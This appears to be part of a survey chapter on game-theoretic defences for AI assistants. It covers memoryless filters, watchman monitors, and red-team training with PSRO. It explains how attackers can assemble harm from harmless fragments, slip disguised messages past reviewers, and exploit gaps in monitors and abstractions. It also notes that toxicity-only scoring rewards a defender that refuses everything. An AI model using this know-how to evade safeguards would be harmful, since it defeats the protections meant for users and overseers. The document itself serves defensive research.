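Working with beliefs is better than building the whole tree when the conversation is long but only a few facts about its past matter. It is less useful when γ is close to 1. With the same scale and target gap, the bound on how many turns ahead a simulation may have to run is at least 90 for γ = 0.95 and at least 4,600 for γ = 0.999. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), which extends the algorithm to players with restricted strategies, uses γ = 0.999 for games of fixed length and acknowledges that its worst-case bound becomes conservative there. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* removes the discount and lets play continue until it reaches a target state, which would suit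 a conversation that ends when the attacker succeeds or gives up.

The model also has the players move simultaneously, whereas an assistant reads a message before replying. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study a version with alternating, visible moves. They reduce a single stage to a linear program, but over several stages they must account for the private information that each move reveals.

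The defender can safely assume that the attacker sees everything, because an attacker who sees less can't do more damage to the same defence. But this assumption can make the defender too cautious. In the three-message game with hidden reviews, for instance, a one-sided solver would return a loss of 6/7 instead of 4/5.

The number of relevant facts is a more serious obstacle. In the item game, the only thing that matters about the past is the objective. When an attacker assembles something harmful from harmless answers, the state must also record which answers the attacker already has. Thirty possible answers give about a billion combinations, and the solver needs the value of the game at every combination that play can reach.

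## What if the defender cannot remember the whole conversation?

The sequence form requires perfect recall, and many real defenders lack it. A safety filter may read one message at a time. A language model loses the start of a long conversation once the text exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. These defenders lose information they once had and still need. The methods described so far can handle a different problem, in which the defender never sees the user's type.

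*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between imperfect information and imperfect recall with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper has imperfect information because he doesn't see what she chose, but he forgets nothing. The shooter has imperfect recall because her second information set contains histories in which she herself made different moves.

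Developers may also deliberately build systems that forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention privacy rules that forbid storing data about a person, and distributed systems whose parts must act before they receive information from each other. Game theorists can model such a system as a single player who forgets at one point what it knew at another.

### The two-fragment game

Suppose a conversation has two turns, and two pieces of information, A and B, are harmless separately but harmful together. A benign user asks for one piece in either turn and makes small talk in the other. A malicious user asks for both pieces, in either order. The assistant answers or refuses each request.

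A defender that remembers the conversation can answer the first request and then refuse to give the other piece, so it helps every benign user and never causes harm.

Suppose the defender sees only the latest message. If it always gives both pieces, a malicious user always succeeds. If it gives only A, it causes no harm but never helps a user who wants B. It can do better by tossing a coin at the start of each conversation to decide which piece to give out. It then helps each benign user half the time and still never gives anyone both pieces. If it tosses a new coin at every request, it also helps benign users half the time, but it gives a malicious user both pieces with probability 1/4.

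| Defence | Probability of harm | Help to the worst-served benign user |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the conversation | 0 | 1 |
| No memory, always gives A and never B | 0 | 0 |
| No memory, one coin per conversation | 0 | 1/2 |
| No memory, a fresh coin at each request | 1/4 | 1/2 |

(These results don't change if the memoryless defender knows the turn number, because benign requests can come at either turn. If they always came at turn 1, it could answer then and refuse everything at turn 2.)

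The single coin is a mixed strategy and the fresh coins are a behavioural one. With perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem would make them interchangeable. Here they differ, because only the single coin can link the decisions about A and B. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies from their analysis because this kind of coordination implies a form of memory. But the defender only has to keep one bit, or recompute it from something that stays the same throughout, such as the conversation's identification number. The bit contains nothing about what the user wrote.

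The difference is large when the developer tolerates little harm. With fresh draws, a defender that answers each request with probability a causes harm with probability a², so under a 1% harm limit it can help only 10% of the time. With one draw per conversation, it can give both pieces in 1% of conversations and one random piece in the rest, which helps each benign user 50.5% of the time. The single draw also works better when harm requires more pieces. If harm requires ten, a defender that withholds one random piece per conversation helps a user who wants a single piece 90% of the time and never causes harm. A defender that uses fresh draws with the same 90% chance of answering gives away all ten pieces in 35% of malicious conversations.

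The sequence form cannot describe the fresh draws, because a memoryless defender must give B with the same probability b whether or not it has given A. If a is the probability of giving A, the probability of harm is ab. Replacing this product with a new unknown c doesn't help, because a and b also appear separately in the formulas for benign users, and the constraint c = ab isn't linear.

### Why an equilibrium may not exist

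We can make the two-fragment game zero-sum by counting a refused benign request as a loss of 1, the same as harm, and letting an opponent choose the user. The opponent can choose a user who wants A, one who wants B, or a malicious one who wants both.

If the defender draws once per conversation, it can give only A, only B, or both, each with probability 1/3. Every kind of user then causes an expected loss of 1/3. The opponent can guarantee an expected loss of at least 1/3 by choosing the three kinds of user with equal probability, because every deterministic plan fails with at least one of them. The value in mixed strategies is therefore 1/3.

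If the defender draws afresh at each request, it does best to answer every request with the same probability a. The loss is 1 − a from a benign user and a² from a malicious one. These are equal at a = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, where the loss is about 0.382. This is the smallest loss the defender can guarantee, but the opponent cannot guarantee a loss above 1/3. The two numbers would be equal at an equilibrium, so this game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Tewolde and colleagues' shoot-out, a variation on a game that Philipp Wichardt published in 2008, has no such equilibrium either.

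A solver restricted to behavioural strategies therefore cannot reduce the saddle-point gap to zero, and in this example the gap stays at 0.049 or more. The gap still bounds how much the defender could improve, but it can no longer be used to tell whether the solver has found the best strategy available.

The best probability, about 0.618, is also irrational, although every payoff is 0 or 1. In a zero-sum game with perfect recall and rational payoffs, there is always an optimal strategy with rational probabilities. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) proves that there may be no such strategy even under a mild form of forgetting.

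Neither problem arises with mixed strategies, in which La Malfa and colleagues state the value of their dialogue game.

### How hard it is to find a good defence

The hard part is choosing a behavioural defence. Checking a given one is still easy because the attacker remembers everything, so one backward pass over the tree finds its best response, as before.

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for a single forgetful player who faces only chance moves. A forgetful defender faces this kind of problem when computing a best response to an attacker whose strategy is known. With perfect recall, a player can find the best strategy in polynomial time.

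Čermák and colleagues use a game built from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to prove that the two-player problem is hard. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether one assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". In the game, a forgetful player secretly picks one of n clauses and the opponent guesses which. If the guess is wrong, the forgetful player gets nothing. If it is right, the forgetful player, who no longer remembers which clause it picked, sets that clause's three variables one at a time and gets n if the values satisfy the clause.

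If some assignment satisfies every clause, the forgetful player can pick a clause at random and use that assignment. The opponent guesses correctly with probability 1/n, so the expected payoff is 1. If no such assignment exists, no behavioural strategy can guarantee 1, because the player must treat x₃ the same way whichever clause it comes from. A fast method for finding the best behavioural strategy would therefore solve 3-SAT.

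The opponent in this game has perfect recall, as an attacker in a dialogue usually does. If the forgetful player could draw a strategy at random before play, this game would no longer be difficult, because the player could choose a clause together with values that satisfy it. In general, though, computing a forgetful player's best mixed strategy is also NP-hard.

Even determining whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that the approximate version of this question is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which one player has perfect recall.

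### Forgetting only one's own moves

The player in the 3-SAT game forgets only a choice it made itself. Game theorists call this A-loss recall. A player has A-loss recall if, for any two histories it cannot tell apart, either its own moves were the same in both or it made different moves at some earlier information set that both histories pass through. A defender that remembers every user message but none of its own replies has A-loss recall.

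This kind of forgetting does not hurt the defender if it randomly picks a complete plan before the conversation starts. Čermák and colleagues prove that a player with A-loss recall has essentially the same deterministic plans as one with perfect recall. The defender can work out its earlier replies from the plan and the user's messages. A developer can therefore solve the perfect-recall game with the sequence form, make all the random choices in advance, and store a random seed instead of the replies.

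The memoryless defender in the two-fragment game forgets what the user asked for, so it doesn't have A-loss recall. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extended the known methods to some games of this kind by reordering the moves. Suppose chance picks one of two contexts. The player sees the context and makes a first decision, then forgets the context and makes a second decision. The player lacks A-loss recall because it has forgotten a chance move. But the probability of each outcome is the product of its move probabilities, which doesn't depend on their order. Putting the second decision first therefore leaves the payoff formula unchanged, and in the new game the player forgets only its own move.

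Games that allow such a reordering have shuffled A-loss recall. An algorithm can test for this property and find the new order in time proportional to the number of leaves in the game tree. Computing the best strategy for a single player then takes polynomial time.

No reordering works for the two-fragment game, because no decision occurs in every conversation. For example, a benign user who wants A never makes the defender decide about B. Gimbert and colleagues handle such cases by adding the missing decisions to the game. They prove that this always works if a player never meets the same information set twice in one play, but that the new game can be exponentially larger.

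They measure the difficulty by the shuffle depth, k. For a game with n leaves, their algorithm takes time of order n^(k+1). The two-fragment game has depth 1. If there are m pieces and any two of them are harmful together, the depth is m − 1, so the bound on running time grows exponentially with m.

For two players, the polynomial-time results cover a player with perfect recall who maximises its guaranteed payoff against a forgetful opponent. In a dialogue, they give the largest loss the attacker can guarantee, which equals the value when the defender randomises only once per conversation. Any forgetful defence has a worst-case loss at least this large. Čermák and colleagues proved that the developer's problem, finding the best behavioural strategy for a forgetful defender, is NP-hard.

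### When memory is indispensable

The coin in the two-fragment game works because harm depends on what the assistant has already said, so giving B is safe if it refused to give A. Other dialogues lack this property. Suppose a user of the bank's assistant names an account and later writes "go ahead", and a filter that reads only the latest message decides whether the assistant acts. Acting is harmful exactly when the account belongs to someone else, whatever the assistant said in between.

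La Malfa and colleagues call a message of this kind an ambiguous fragment. It has to meet three conditions:

- After one series of prompts, answering it is necessary and sufficient for giving a benign user some help.
- After another series, answering it certainly causes harm and refusing it certainly prevents harm.
- The message is harmless by itself, whatever the reply.

The first two conditions must hold regardless of the defender's replies at other turns.

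They prove that if an ambiguous fragment exists, no memoryless defender can keep the probability of harm at zero and still help that benign user. Let p be the probability that the defender answers the fragment. The defender sees only the fragment, so p is the same after the harmful and benign series of prompts. An attacker can send the harmful series whatever the replies are, so the probability of harm is at least p. Zero harm therefore requires p = 0, which means the benign user gets no help.

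The same argument gives a bound for defenders that accept some risk. Helpfulness lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 after a refusal, so the expected help is at most p, which is at most the worst-case probability of harm. Choosing a plan at random before the conversation doesn't raise this limit, because the argument uses only the overall probability of an answer. The second condition fails in the two-fragment game because a malicious user can send both requests but cannot make the assistant answer the first, so no request is certain to complete the harm.

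Reading only the last few prompts doesn't solve the problem in general. For any window shorter than the conversation, La Malfa and colleagues construct a benign and a malicious conversation that differ only in the first prompt. By the last turn, that prompt has left the window, so the defender must answer with the same probability in both conversations, and the previous argument applies.

This result shows that such conversations can exist for every window, but not how common they are, and it doesn't apply when the window covers the whole conversation. It also assumes that the window contains only the user's prompts. La Malfa and colleagues leave out the defender's replies because a defender that can read its own replies can use them to carry information forward. A language model with a shortened context normally sees its recent replies, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. However,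 the model would benefit only if it repeated the relevant facts in its replies before those facts left the window.

### A running safety record

In the helpfulness problem from the discussion of non-zero-sum payoffs, the defender read the latest prompt and a running summary. La Malfa and colleagues call this summary a watchman. It has a finite number of states, and each new state depends only on the previous state, the defender's last reply and the new prompt, so the watchman cannot reread the conversation. A watchman with a single state is equivalent to no memory, and one with a state for every possible history is equivalent to perfect recall, so their three observation models belong to one family.

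As before, the defender refuses only when the history is unsafe, meaning that an answer now could lead to harm even if the defender refused every later prompt. An exact watchman never uses the same state for a safe and an unsafe history. This prevents all harm because the history was safe when the defender last answered a prompt, and the defender refused everything after that, so by definition no harm can follow. In the two-fragment game, the watchman only needs to record which pieces the assistant has given out, and it produces the defence that always helps.

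The proof again assumes that refusing everything is harmless. This is usually reasonable, but a refusal can reveal information. For example, an assistant that refuses B only after giving A reveals that the two belong together.

The guarantee of helpfulness needs stronger assumptions. First, the history must be safe whenever a benign user needs an answer. If some benign users in the two-fragment game needed both pieces, no amount of memory would let the assistant help them fully without also helping a malicious user who asks the same questions. Second, if several benign histories lead to the same prompt and the same safe state, one answer must be useful in all of them. A record that keeps only safety information may lose details needed for a good answer.

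### How large the record must be

La Malfa and colleagues prove that an exact watchman may need exponentially many states. In their example there are m fragments, and the defender causes harm if it answers any prompt once all m have appeared in the user's messages. Suppose the watchman used the same state for two different sets of fragments seen so far. One set contains a fragment, say the third, that the other lacks. Now let the user send exactly the fragments missing from the first set. This completes the first set but not the second, which still lacks the third fragment. The watchman started from the same state and received the same messages, so it ends in the same state in both cases, although one history is unsafe and the other is safe. It therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^m sets. (The proof requires a conversation of at least 2m turns.)

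With 30 fragments, a belief-based solver would have to compute a value for each of these billion combinations. The watchman needs to store only one combination at a time, as a list of 30 yes-or-no entries.

The lower bound also applies only to exact watchmen. A defender could count requests for fragments, including repeats, and refuse everything from the m-th request on. This defender never causes harm and needs only m + 1 states, but it will sometimes refuse a benign user who has asked for the same fragment several times.

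A second lower bound concerns computation. Suppose the watchman has stored N items and must decide whether any subset of them, combined with a new prompt, is harmful, but can only check by submitting subsets to a judge one at a time. If the judge's verdicts follow no pattern, any subset the watchman hasn't submitted could be the harmful one, so a deterministic method may need all 2^N queries. A randomised method that errs at most a third of the time needs at least a third as many on average, which is about 350,000 queries for 20 items.

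Harmful information usually follows a pattern, because an extra fact rarely makes a dangerous collection safe. La Malfa and colleagues point out that if adding items never removes the harm, a single query about the whole collection is enough. The query bound then no longer applies, although a real judge may miss something in a long text that it would detect in a short one.

### Imperfect monitors

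A real monitor makes mistakes. Let δ be the largest probability that it labels an unsafe history as safe. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the probability of harm over N turns is at most Nδ. Harm requires at least one such mistake, and the probability of at least one is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each turn. Over 20 turns, a δ of 1% gives a bound of 20%, and a bound of 1% requires a δ of 0.05%.

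Wrongly flagging useful histories doesn't add up in this way. If the monitor wrongly flags a useful history with probability at most 5%, the defender keeps at least 95% of the exact watchman's helpfulness, however long the conversation is. This result needs the same assumptions about helpfulness and benign users as the earlier proof that this defence is optimal.

In the bound on harm, δ is the monitor's error rate on the worst history that an attacker could bring about, counting only the monitor's own randomness. The bound is easy to misuse because δ can be mistaken for the error rate on a test set. A deterministic monitor that misses a single unsafe history has δ = 1, which makes the bound useless. If one test conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that labels everything safe is 99.9% accurate on the test set but never detects an attack.

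The same distinction affects how much data a developer needs. Suppose ten of 40 known fragments are harmful together, and the developer doesn't know which ten. By La Malfa and colleagues' formula, about 3,100 labelled conversations are enough to learn, with 95% confidence, a rule that mislabels at most 1% of similar conversations. But every mistake this rule makes is to label an unsafe conversation safe. Identifying the ten fragments with 95% confidence takes at least 12 million labelled conversations if each contains at most 12 of the fragments. A developer who can construct test conversations can identify all ten in 40 queries by leaving out one fragment at a time and checking whether the other 39 are still harmful.

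### Memory across conversations

All these results treat one conversation as the whole game. La Malfa and colleagues prove that several coordinated attackers are equivalent to a single attacker if the defender observes all their prompts together. An assistant that serves many users at once usually doesn't observe their prompts together. Tewolde and colleagues note that when several copies of an agent run in the same environment, one copy may not know what another has learned, so game theorists can model them as one player with imperfect recall.

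In the two-fragment game, a watchman that starts over with each conversation gives out fragment A in one conversation and fragment B in the next. Tossing a new coin in each conversation to decide which fragment to give only delays the harm. A malicious user who asks for both fragments each time has both after two conversations with probability 1/2. To prevent harm without any memory across conversations, the assistant has to withhold the same fragment from everyone permanently. It could instead keep a record for each user, but that works only if users can't easily open new accounts, and it requires the assistant to store personal history that privacy rules may forbid it to keep.

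## Can these solvers handle natural language?

Every method described so far needs a finite list of moves at each information set, but a person can type far too many different messages to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens. A developer therefore has to replace the real dialogue with an abstraction, a smaller game in which each move stands for many messages. Researchers have used instructions to a language model, clusters of similar messages, and entire language models as the moves. Solvers can handle all of these, but the solvers' guarantees apply only to the smaller game, and the developer has to work out what they mean for the real one.

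### From text to a strategy and back

Gemp and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the whole process. One of their games is a trade of fruit by email, and it works as follows:

1. A program generates the setting. Bob, for example, has one apple and two bananas, and he values an apple at 10 and a banana at 5. Suzy has her own fruit and her own values, and neither player sees the other's.
2. The developer lists the moves. Here they are instructions to write in a calm, assertive or submissive tone, or in any tone.
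3. A language model writes Bob's first message under each instruction, and each message becomes a branch of the tree. The model then writes Suzy's replies to each of these messages, and so on until the players reach a deal or a limit on messages.
4. A judge, also a language model, reads each finished dialogue and calculates the payoffs. If Alina gives Elroy two kiwis for a banana, and both value a kiwi at 1 and a banana at 5, Alina gains 3 and Elroy loses 3.
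5. CFR solves the tree and returns a probability for each tone at each information set.
6. During play, a program draws a tone from these probabilities and adds the instruction to the prompt, and the model writes the message.

Most of the computation goes into building the tree. With four tones and one sampled message per tone, a four-message dialogue requires 340 generated messages and 256 judgements. A six-message dialogue requires 5,460 generated messages and 4,096 judgements. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to run the language model is a serious limitation.

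The tests covered fruit trading, meeting scheduling and debates, and used models from Google's PaLM 2 family. In the table, the gain is what a player gets by switching from the "any" instruction to the solver's strategy while the opponent keeps using "any". The remaining incentive is NashConv, the total that the players could still gain by deviating when both follow the solver. Both are averages over 200 generated games. The last column shows how often a PaLM 2 model could tell from a message which instruction had produced it.

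| Domain | Gain from the solver's strategy | Remaining incentive to deviate | Instruction recognised (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 | 47% (33%) |
| Scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 | 26% (14%) |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 | 43% (33%) |

The gains are about four times the remaining incentives to deviate. Scheduling and trading are not zero-sum, so CFR had no general guarantee of finding a Nash equilibrium, but the low incentives are evidence that it came close. However, both numbers come from the same trees and judge, and the judge's payoffs in scheduling and trading were off by 6% to 7% of the range on average. They also count only deviations to other instructions on the list. None of the domains involves an attacker trying to cause harm, and PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a current assistant would withstand an attack.

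The low recognition rates are less damaging than they look because the judge scores the messages that the model actually wrote. "Submissive" is only a label for whatever the model writes when given that instruction. If several instructions lead to similar messages, the players have less choice than the list suggests. Rare failures are a bigger problem for a defender. If an assistant told to refuse still answers 1% of the time, a tree built with one sampled reply per instruction will almost certainly record the refusal as safe.

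The model's wording during play will usually differ from the wording in the tree, so the solver's table has no entry for the next turn. Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network that can fill this gap by predicting the solver's probabilities from a numerical encoding of the dialogue. They then let two players in new games choose whether the network or the unguided model should negotiate for them. At equilibrium, the players chose the network 76% of the time in fruit trading but only 44% of the time in scheduling. Gemp and colleagues say this is probably because the encoding contains little information about which day is best.

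A language model can also write the game tree from a description of the rules. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, split this task into finding the information sets and then writing code for the whole tree, with up to three attempts to fix errors. GPT-4o produced a correct tree at least once in five tries for all 18 test games, but in all five tries for only 11 of them. Information sets were the main difficulty. Without the separate step for finding them, the model produced a correct tree even once for only two of the 11 games with imperfect information. For the largest game, a simplified poker with 25 decision nodes, two of the five trees were correct. Deng and colleagues checked the trees by hand, which would be impractical for a long dialogue. A wrong information set is also hard to notice later, because a solver will still find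 an equilibrium of the wrong game.

### Moves learned from text

A fixed list of instructions is limited to what its designer thought of. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the moves from messages written by a language model. In its version of Werewolf, two werewolves know each other and try to eliminate five villagers. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player. Each day everyone talks and then votes on whom to remove. The night moves and votes are already finite, so only the discussion needs an abstraction.

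The model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first plays against itself. At each discussion turn, it writes several candidate statements that use different strategies, and the program picks one at random. An embedding model turns each statement into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means groups the vectors for each role into k clusters. CFR, with neural networks to estimate the regrets, then solves a game in which the players' moves are these clusters instead of sentences.

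To get back to text, Xu and colleagues retrain the language model by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The regret of a statement's cluster determines which answer counts as better. The paper describes lower regret as preferable, although under its own formula a higher regret marks a move that would have done better. The retrained model then plays against itself again, and its new statements produce new clusters. In the first round, one of the werewolves' clusters contained statements that accidentally gave them away. By later rounds this cluster had disappeared, and there were new ones for inventing the results of a Seer's investigation and for defending a fellow werewolf.

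Xu and colleagues compared the final agent with four others, each playing 100 games per side against the final agent:

| Agent | How it chooses what to say | Wins as werewolves | Wins as villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Prompting only | 58% | 16% |
| ReCon | Prompting only | 60% | 16% |
| Cicero-like | Reinforcement learning over 13 fixed moves | 66% | 21% |
| Strategic Language Agent | Reinforcement learning over candidates from a fixed model | 69% | 25% |
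| Xu and colleagues' agent | Clusters, CFR and retraining | 73% | 27% |

The last row shows the agent playing against itself, so its two win rates add up to 100%. The agent leads the prompted agents by a fairly large margin, but it leads the Strategic Language Agent by only four points on one side and two on the other. With 100 games per figure, a difference that small could easily be chance. Removing the retraining step lowered the win rate from 70% to 63% for werewolves and from 30% to 25% for villagers, which could also easily be chance. The Cicero-like agent is the closest to using a fixed list of instructions, but it also differs from the new agent in its learning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned clusters.

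Werewolf also has more than two players, and the villagers share a goal but not their information, so CFR's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply. And win rates against five particular opponents don't show how well the agent would do against a best response.

### Growing the game with best responses

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanier and colleagues build on. PSRO solves the game using only a pool of strategies, then searches outside the pool as well for each player's best response to that solution. It adds the best responses that improve on the current strategies to the pool and repeats the process.

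The one-review game illustrates this. Suppose the pool starts with only "review message 1" for the defender and "strike at turn 1" for the attacker. The loss is 0. The attacker's best response to this defender is to wait, so waiting joins the pool. The attacker now waits in the restricted game, and the loss is 2. The defender's best response is to save the review, so that joins the pool too. The restricted game is now the original two-by-two table, whose solution gives a loss of 2/3. Neither player has a better response outside the pool, so the algorithm has solved the full game.

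At each of the first two stages, the algorithm also had an exact equilibrium of the restricted game. In both equilibria, the defender always reviewed message 1, a strategy whose worst-case loss in the full game was 2. A small saddle-point gap within the pool is therefore meaningful only if the search for best responses is thorough.

This search is always approximate in language. When Gemp and colleagues applied PSRO to fruit trading, they used a language model to generate new instructions, tried each one against the current equilibrium and kept the one with the highest payoff. Starting from the original four tones, the method added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". "Submissive" was the most likely tone at first, but by the end players mostly used assertive, angry and enthusiastic ones. The method can find moves its designer left out, but a round without improvement shows only that none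 of the sampled instructions helped.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, used PSRO for a conversation between an attacker (the red team) and a defender (the blue team). Their Red Teaming Game has two levels: a model chooses tokens one at a time within each sentence, and the two sides take turns between sentences, as in the dialogue games described earlier. Ma and colleagues reject applying CFR directly to this tree because searching the whole vocabulary at every token would take far too much computation.

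They instead solve a game written as a table, where each row is a complete red-team model, each column is a complete blue-team model, and each entry is how toxic the blue team's answers are when the two models talk over several rounds. To add a row, they train a new red-team model by PPO against the current mixture of blue-team models, and they add columns in the same way. All the models have about 3 billion parameters. A separate model, trained on human judgements of safety, scores the toxicity.

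Training a single attacker against a fixed defender tends to produce the same few attacks. In an earlier experiment that Ma and colleagues cite, 55% of a red team's prompts were about stealing and 23% about killing. Ma and colleagues counter this with a bonus for new models whose output differs in meaning from that of the models already in the pool. Their proof of convergence to an approximate equilibrium requires this bonus to fade to zero and the best responses to become nearly exact. PPO training doesn't guarantee nearly exact best responses.

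Ma and colleagues define the table's equilibrium only over mixtures of models already in the two pools. The payoffs also measure toxicity but not helpfulness, so a blue-team model that refuses everything would score well, as it would in La Malfa and colleagues' model.

The methods differ in how much of the conversation one move covers:

| A move is | Source of the moves | How it becomes text |
|---|---|---|
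| An instruction for one message | A developer, or a language model that proposes new ones | The model follows the instruction |
| A cluster of similar messages | Samples from a language model | A retrained model writes messages from good clusters |
| A language model for the whole conversation | Reinforcement learning against the current mixture | The chosen model writes every message |

Using whole models keeps the table small but loses the advantage of the sequence form. A solver that works with instructions can combine a good opening from one strategy with a good second message from another, while a solver that works with whole models has to train a new model to get that combination. To play the solution, the developer draws one model before each conversation and uses it throughout.

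### What abstraction does to the guarantee

Suppose every message the attacker could send belongs to some cluster, and the defender's strategy depends only on the clusters. Suppose also that the true expected loss of each conversation is within τ of the loss that the abstract game assigns to it. As with a judge's errors, if the abstract game has the value v̂ and the solver stopped with a gap of ε, the defender's true loss is at most

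v̂ + ε + τ.

The bound uses v̂ rather than the value of the real game, which may be lower because a defender who distinguishes between messages in the same cluster may do better. Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm proved more general bounds for extensive-form games, including games where the merged situations also differ in their chance probabilities. All these bounds are useful only when the merged situations are similar.

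Similar wording doesn't ensure similar losses. The messages "change my phone number to the one on my old account" and "change my phone number to the one below" are close in meaning, but only the second may give a thief access to the account. Suppose a cluster contains ten messages, one of which causes a loss of 1 while the others cause none. If the developer scores the cluster by its average, its loss is 0.1. An attacker will always send the dangerous message and cause a loss of 1, so τ is 0.9. Scoring the cluster by its worst message removes the need for τ in the guarantee, but the defender will then treat the nine harmless messages as if they were dangerous.

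A more detailed abstraction can also produce a worse defence. Suppose a developer models the one-review game but forgets that the attacker can wait. If the only defence in the model is to save the review for message 2, the defender's true worst-case loss is 1. If the developer then adds the option of reviewing message 1, the solver switches to it because it reduces the loss in the model from 1 to 0, but the true worst-case loss rises to 2. In 2009, Kevin Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in small poker games, where finer abstractions sometimes produced more exploitable strategies. They also proved that giving a player more options cannot make that player's strategy more exploitable if the opponent is modelled in full.

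If the model omits some of the defender's replies, the computed value is too high, but the guarantee still holds because the defender can keep to the listed replies. If it omits some of the attacker's messages, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Suppose the attacker in the one-review game can disguise a harmful message so that the reviewer doesn't recognise it. Sending it at turn 2 causes a loss of 2 whatever the defender does, three times the computed value of 2/3, even though the saddle-point gap in the original model is still zero.

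The defender also needs a rule for messages that aren't in the model. The simplest is to treat a new message like the nearest one in the model. Early programs for no-limit poker did this with bet sizes outside their models, and opponents could exploit the rounding by choosing bets that the program would round badly. Libratus instead added the opponent's actual bet to the tree and re-solved the rest of the hand. A dialogue system could do the same with an unexpected message, but it would have to generate and evaluate a new set of continuations before replying. Xu and colleagues point out that a language agent with an optimal strategy for a limited set of moves can still lose badly to a message outside that set.

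### Moves that are only sometimes available

In a common design, the defender samples several candidate replies from a language model at each turn and chooses one of them, so it has only some of the possible replies available, and these vary from one conversation to the next. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies extensive-form games in which chance decides which moves a player can use. It focuses on the version in which players learn which moves are available only when they reach an information set.

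Suppose the reviewer in the one-review game is always free at turn 2 but only half the time at turn 1, and the attacker can't tell whether the reviewer is free. The defender can still review message 1 with the optimal probability of 1/3 by reviewing it two thirds of the time when the reviewer is free, so the loss stays at 2/3. If the reviewer is free only a quarter of the time at turn 1, the defender can't review message 1 with a probability above 1/4. Its best strategy is then to review message 1 whenever the reviewer is free, and the loss rises to 3/4.

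As the example suggests, the payoffs depend only on the overall probability of each move, not on how the defender behaves for each combination of available moves. This matters because ten moves have 1,023 possible combinations. Schwarz and colleagues prove that a strategy with one positive weight per sequence of the original game can approximate any target as closely as desired. The player chooses among the available moves in proportion to their weights.

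Their algorithm, CAT-CFR, finds the target probabilities. Because a fixed move may be unavailable, it measures regret against the best fixed ranking of moves, with the player always using the highest-ranked move available. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected regret after T rounds is at most 16·|Σ|·√T, where |Σ| is the number of the player's sequences in the original game. For the defender in the two-turn dialogue, who has 43 sequences, the bound on average regret falls below 0.01 after about 4.7 billion rounds. A further procedure turns the probabilities into weights, and the resulting strategies have a gap of order T^(−1/4). In experiments on small poker and pursuit games, both stages converged as the theory predicts.

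These results apply only partly to sampled replies. The theory requires a fixed, finite list of moves, so a developer would first have to group the candidate replies into clusters. It also assumes that availability is independent across information sets and players, and that it doesn't affect the payoffs. A model that fails to propose a refusal at one turn is probably less likely to propose one at the next, which violates independence unless the information sets record the cause. Schwarz and colleagues show that without independence, even an approximate equilibrium may have no compact description.

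The attacker's influence is a more serious problem. Jailbreak prompts often work by making a refusal less likely, so the attacker partly controls which replies are available. If two wordings belong to the same cluster but only one suppresses refusals, it is wrong to assign that cluster a fixed probability that a refusal is available. The developer can avoid the worst case by adding a standard refusal to every set of candidates, so that refusing is always possible. Schwarz and colleagues didn't test their method on language, so we don't know how much the remaining violations matter.

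### Can a language model carry out a mixed strategy?

A solution is useful only if the assistant can follow it. The optimal defence in the one-review game is to review message 1 with probability 1/3, and a developer might put this instruction in the assistant's prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether models can follow such instructions, using three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

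In one task, six models had to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, which ranged from 1% to 99%. When they reasoned before answering, they nearly always chose the more likely letter, and four of them did so every time the two probabilities were unequal. A defender that did this in the one-review game would always save its review, which raises its worst-case loss from 2/3 to 1. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't produce the right frequencies in any of the open-weight models.

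Showing the models their previous choices led to a different error. When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences of ten decisions, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12 of the 48. The overall frequency is nearly right, but an attacker who can count the reviews so far can often predict whether another is coming.

When the six models could request random numbers, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what exact randomisation would produce in samples of this size.

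Choosing the right probabilities was harder. Foster also had the models play matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In equilibrium, the first player chooses "top" half the time, however large that player's prize for matching on "top". But with the largest prize, and without random numbers, the models chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like the 96% of human subjects in an earlier experiment. An attacker in the one-review game would make a similar mistake by always waiting for the more valuable late strike. In all the replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 that Foster read closely, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single choice.

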